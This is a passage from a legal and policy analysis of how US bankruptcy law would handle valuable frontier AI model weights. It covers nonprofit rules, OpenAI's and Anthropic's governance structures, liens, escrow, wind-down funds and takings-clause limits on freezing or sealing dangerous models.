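The railroad rules are the closest template for valuable AI weights. They apply to profit-making companies with assets that buyers want, and they require a judge to consider people who are not creditors. The bank approach would give the government more control, but it needs an agency with the staff and expertise to run or seal a frontier model, and the United States does not have one.

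### The rules for nonprofits

Congress added three provisions for nonprofits to the Bankruptcy Code in 2005. Sections 363(d) and 1129(a)(16) require a bankrupt nonprofit to follow the laws that normally govern its transfers, whether it sells property during the case or transfers it under a Chapter 11 plan. Under section 541(f), a tax-exempt charity can transfer property to an organization that isn't a tax-exempt charity only under the conditions that would apply outside bankruptcy. The 2005 act also lets state attorneys general, who supervise charities, appear in court on these questions.

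Creditors also cannot force a nonprofit into bankruptcy, under section 303(a), or convert its Chapter 11 case to Chapter 7 without its agreement, under section 1112(c). If a nonprofit developer owned its model weights, its creditors therefore could not use a Chapter 7 trustee to sell the weights against its wishes.

But creditors could ask the court to dismiss the case, and then sue or foreclose under state law. The nonprofit rules do not cancel debts or let a charity destroy property its creditors are relying on. As *HHH Choices* showed, the rules can make a judge take the charity's mission seriously when choosing between buyers, but that falls short of a freeze.

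The rules would not apply to a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company have chosen. Section 363(d) covers a corporation that is not "a moneyed business, commercial corporation, or trust". In *23andMe*, Walsh read this as covering only nonprofits, and public benefit corporations are for-profit companies. One could argue that a company with a public mission is not merely a moneyed business, but that would be very hard to argue for a company listed on Nasdaq.

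TTAM, which bought 23andMe, is a "non-profit public-benefit corporation". The term is confusing, but the nonprofit rules would apply if TTAM went bankrupt. As part of the purchase, TTAM also agreed to limits on future asset sales and bankruptcy transactions.

### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Fortune (2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent. The nonprofit rules would govern the sale of the Foundation's shares in OpenAI Group if the Foundation went bankrupt, but they would not govern the sale of OpenAI Group's weights if OpenAI Group went bankrupt.

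The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, reports the terms that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced in 2025. Under these terms, the Foundation alone appoints and removes OpenAI Group's directors, who may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. A committee of the Foundation's board can also halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has scrutinized the restructuring, cites testimony from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, that the committee has used its authority to delay releases.

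These powers could matter early in a Chapter 11 case, when the Foundation's directors would normally remain in charge. They could withhold a model while they looked for a safer buyer. But they would then owe a duty to creditors, and a rule requiring them to ignore stockholders' financial interests does not clearly let them ignore creditors' claims. If they refused to sell, creditors could ask the court for a trustee, whom the Foundation could not remove.

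Anthropic's founders gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a similar role. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock market listing, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a majority of the board but carries no right to money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. The company's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so its power is limited even while the company is healthy.

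A Chapter 11 plan could cancel the trust's stock. Courts compensate owners for what their shares are worth, and stock with no economic rights is worth nothing. The trust might try to elect new directors before then. In *Johns-Manville* (1986), the federal appeals court for New York held that shareholders of a bankrupt company can normally still call a meeting to elect directors, but suggested that they would probably lose this right if the company was insolvent. If the board sold the weights under section 363, the trust would control a company that no longer owned them.

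In bankruptcy, Anthropic's suppliers would gain influence and the trust would lose it. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google owns 13.4 percent, but Zinner explains that their shares have no vote on general matters. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. If it failed, its computing suppliers would probably be among the largest creditors voting on a Chapter 11 plan.

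Anthropic is much less likely to fail suddenly than it was in 2025. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considered whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt AI startups, using a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 share sales. A $20 billion judgment would take about a sixth of that. A collapse in revenue would be more dangerous, since $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within a year of September 30, 2026.

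### Buying the weights to seal them

A government or charity can already buy a model at auction and seal it if it can match the other bidders' price. This method is the most likely to survive bankruptcy because it is an ordinary section 363 sale. The estate receives full value, so the trustee has nothing to undo, and the buyer can ask for title free of existing liens. The buyer would need to make sure the estate deleted its own copies, and could not recall copies that customers or partners already had.

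A charity would also be a fairly safe long-term owner. If it ran short of money, its creditors could not force it into bankruptcy, and the nonprofit rules would govern any sale of the weights. A government might be less reliable, since its military or intelligence agencies could want to use the model. The law that funded a government purchase could forbid such use, but a later Congress could repeal the ban.

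Proposals for public purchases after an AI crash have aims other than a freeze. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, recommends that governments consider buying bankrupt companies' data centers cheaply and turning them into a public cloud. National laboratories could run the data centers for researchers, which would keep the chips in use. The paper also advises government bidders not to push up the price, but a bidder who wanted to seal a model would have to do so if a rival developer kept bidding.

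*No More Bailouts*, from the Political Economy Research Institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, proposes that Congress require failing AI firms and their creditors to go through bankruptcy without federal money. If the government bought a failed firm's model weights at their full auction price, creditors would receive as much as they might from a rescue, even though the firm closed. A strict ban on federal money could therefore rule out such a purchase and leave only charities able to buy a model and seal it.

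### A lien held by a safety foundation

A foundation could also lend a developer money before it fails and take a lien on the weights. Suppose the foundation, instead of a bank, had made the $400 million loan in the earlier auction example. A rival developer offers $600 million for the model. The foundation can match this by bidding its $400 million loan and adding $200 million in cash. If the unsecured creditors agree to give up their $170 million, the foundation needs only $30 million in cash, for the costs of the case.

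The foundation still spends up to $600 million in total, but it loses the money only if the developer fails, because a successful developer repays the loan with interest. The drawback is that the foundation's $400 million would help train the model that the foundation might later have to seal. The foundation could avoid adding to the developer's funds by refinancing an existing bank loan, though the developer would probably accept only if the foundation offered better terms than the bank.

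The lien has to secure a real debt. If a developer gave a foundation a lien for nothing, and was insolvent at the time or became insolvent as a result, a trustee could cancel it as a *fraudulent transfer* under section 548. A transfer can be "fraudulent" in this sense even if the developer's motives were good. Section 548 covers transfers made in the two years before bankruptcy, but section 544 also lets the trustee use state laws, which often cover four.

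If an insolvent company granted a lien for an old debt within the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, a trustee can usually cancel the lien under section 547. The period is a year if the lender was an insider, which might include a foundation that controlled the board. A lien granted for a new loan is much safer, provided that the lender promptly filed public notice of it.

Under section 552, even a valid lien generally does not cover property the estate acquires after the filing, unless that property comes from the original collateral. If the estate finished training a model during the case, the foundation and other creditors could dispute how much of the finished model the lien covered. The court can also give a new lender priority over the foundation if it finds that the foundation's interest remains adequately protected.

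### Consent rights

A developer could instead promise never to transfer its weights without a safety body's consent. If the promise took effect only on insolvency, sections 541(c) and 363(l) would override it. A promise that applied at all times would be more likely to bind a bankruptcy trustee. In *Schauer*, which Walsh followed, a restriction in a farm cooperative's bylaws bound the trustee.

The certificates in *Schauer* existed only because the cooperative had issued them on certain terms, whereas a developer makes its own weights and then promises the safety body not to sell them. A court could treat that promise as an ordinary contract that the estate is free to reject. The safety body would then have a claim for damages, but it would struggle to prove any, because losing a veto costs it no money. The buyer would not be a party to the contract.

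The safety body would be better protected if it owned the weights. It could be a charity that holds title to each new model and licenses it back to the developer, on condition that the developer runs it only on approved, secure servers. The developer's estate would then contain the license but not the weights. It is unclear whether the owner of uncopyrighted weights can veto a new licensee, so a buyer might be able to take over the license, but the buyer would have to accept the same conditions. The charity would have to set this up years before any bankruptcy and give the developer something of real value in return, or a trustee could reclaim the weights. Investors would also be paying to train models that their company did not own.

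A special share, sometimes called a *golden share*, could also give the safety body a veto over a bankruptcy filing. Courts are divided over such vetoes. In *Intervention Energy* (2016), a Delaware bankruptcy judge refused to enforce one held by a lender with a single ownership unit. In *Franchise Services of North America* (2018), the Fifth Circuit upheld the veto of a shareholder that had invested $15 million. In 2020, a Delaware judge declined to enforce even a genuine shareholder's veto. An enforceable veto would block only a voluntary filing, so creditors could still force a for-profit developer into bankruptcy.

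*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on oversight of frontier AI, reaches a similar conclusion about contracts in general. A laboratory facing a halt to its work could withdraw from its contract, restructure, or move the work somewhere the contract does not apply. The paper recommends that funds, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, but expects this to bind only willing companies. For the most powerful systems, it calls for licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions set by statute.

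A cloud provider's conditions might still apply after a bankruptcy. If every large provider refused to run a model without a safety body's approval, a buyer without its own data centers would need that approval too.

### Escrow

In software escrow, a company deposits its code with a neutral custodian, who releases it to customers if the company fails. Businesses that rely on AI are considering the same arrangement for model weights. State of AI, an online guide, explains that a customer who can take the weights can resume work on another platform, while one who has only the training data may need weeks or months to rebuild the model. Escrow has the opposite effect of a freeze, because the vendor's failure puts more copies of the weights into use.

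Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets licensees keep their rights under a supplementary agreement, such as this kind of escrow. No equivalent section protects an agreement to keep the property locked away.

An escrow agreement meant to freeze a model would instruct the custodian to keep the weights sealed unless a safety body agreed to release them. If the developer still owned the weights, they would belong to the estate, and the trustee could ask the court to order the custodian to hand them over. An instruction that took effect on bankruptcy would probably be unenforceable. One that took effect after a failed safety test would be more likely to be enforceable, particularly if the custodian had sealed the weights before the developer filed for bankruptcy. Even then, the trustee could try to reject the escrow agreement and recover the weights.

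Escrow also has a practical weakness, because a developer must keep working copies of any model it is using to serve customers. The custodian could hold the only copy of a model only if it was unreleased or retired.

### A fund for winding down the developer

Owners of nuclear power plants have to show that they can pay to dismantle them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets owners do this by, for example, saving money in an account that is separate from their assets and outside their control. Regulators could require AI developers to build up a similar fund. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, the closest recent proposal, suggests that developers issue catastrophe bonds. A separate company would hold investors' money and pay it out after a defined AI disaster. Under the proposal, regulators could make a minimum amount of this coverage a condition of a license.

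A fund of this kind could survive bankruptcy if an independent trustee held the money for a specified purpose and the developer had no right to take it back, because such money generally stays out of the estate. The developer would have to pay in while it was financially healthy, since a bankruptcy trustee might recover a large last-minute contribution. Payments required by law would be easier to defend against such a claim.

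The fund's size would depend on whether it paid only for custody of the weights or also compensated creditors. If secure storage cost $1 million a year and the fund earned 3 percent a year after inflation, about $33 million would pay for storage indefinitely. Compensating creditors for the loss of a $400 million sale would take twelve times as much. A nuclear fund doesn't have to compensate anyone for a lost sale, because nobody would pay $400 million for a closed reactor. A small custody fund would therefore be useful for abandoned weights, but a valuable model would need the larger fund.

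Oxford Law Blogs (2025) presents a proposal under which all frontier companies would jointly pay for a catastrophe when the damages exceed what the responsible company can pay. Riskier companies would pay more, as riskier banks do to the FDIC. The proposal is meant to compensate victims, not to seal weights, but it could affect who controls the bankruptcy, because someone who pays another party's debt can often take over the creditor's claim. Rival developers might then replace the victims as the largest creditors, with the votes to support or oppose a freeze. They might support one to keep a competitor's model off the market, or oppose it if they want to buy the model themselves.

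### Borrowing costs, compensation and strategic bankruptcies

Lenders would charge more if a court could freeze their collateral. In the earlier example, a lender owed $300 million would recover only $100 million if nobody sold the model. If the developer had a 5 percent chance of going bankrupt each year, and a court would order a freeze in one bankruptcy out of ten, the lender would expect to lose an extra $1 million a year, or about a third of a percentage point on the loan. The increase would be much larger for a developer that was close to failure or whose model was especially dangerous. Supporters of a freeze might consider that a benefit, because lenders would have a reason to ask about safety. The change would have less effect on companies that raise most of their money by selling shares, as Anthropic recently has.

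The Fifth Amendment raises a more serious objection because it requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. In *Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v. Radford* (1935), the Court relied on the amendment to strike down a law that helped bankrupt farmers by reducing mortgage lenders' existing rights. The Court upheld Congress's reorganization of bankrupt northeastern railroads in the 1970s partly because creditors could sue the government for compensation. The government later paid the Penn Central railroad's estate about $2.1 billion.

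A law could reduce the compensation the government would owe by applying only to loans made after its enactment, so that lenders knew the risk when they lent. It could also prohibit dangerous models generally instead of seizing particular ones. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers was not a taking, even though it prevented owners from making the most profitable use of them. The Court has since suggested that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation may make it worthless. An order transferring one company's weights to the government without compensation would be harder to defend.

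A freeze rule could also tempt a developer to file for bankruptcy to reject an agreement with a safety body and then continue under new ownership. Courts can dismiss cases filed in bad faith. In 2023 the Third Circuit dismissed the Chapter 11 case of a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that had filed to deal with talcum powder lawsuits, because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. A developer with plenty of cash would risk the same outcome in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit, but one that was running out of money would not.

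A developer and its lenders might take more risks if they expected the government to buy a dangerous model. Paying the owners nothing would reduce this risk-taking, but lenders would still have less reason to be careful. The government could also pay creditors less than the auction price, but it would need their consent or a law allowing this.

If the rule applied only in bankruptcy, a struggling developer could avoid it by selling its weights before filing, and its lenders would probably insist on this. A law that restricted the transfer and use of dangerous models at all times would close that loophole, and under Walsh's reasoning it would also bind an estate. A 2026 House bill would do part of this. According to Rep. Lieu's office, it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, order an AI model shut down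 or slowed in specified emergencies. The order could apply whether the model's owner was solvent or bankrupt, but it would help only if the secretary recognized the danger and acted before the estate delivered the weights.
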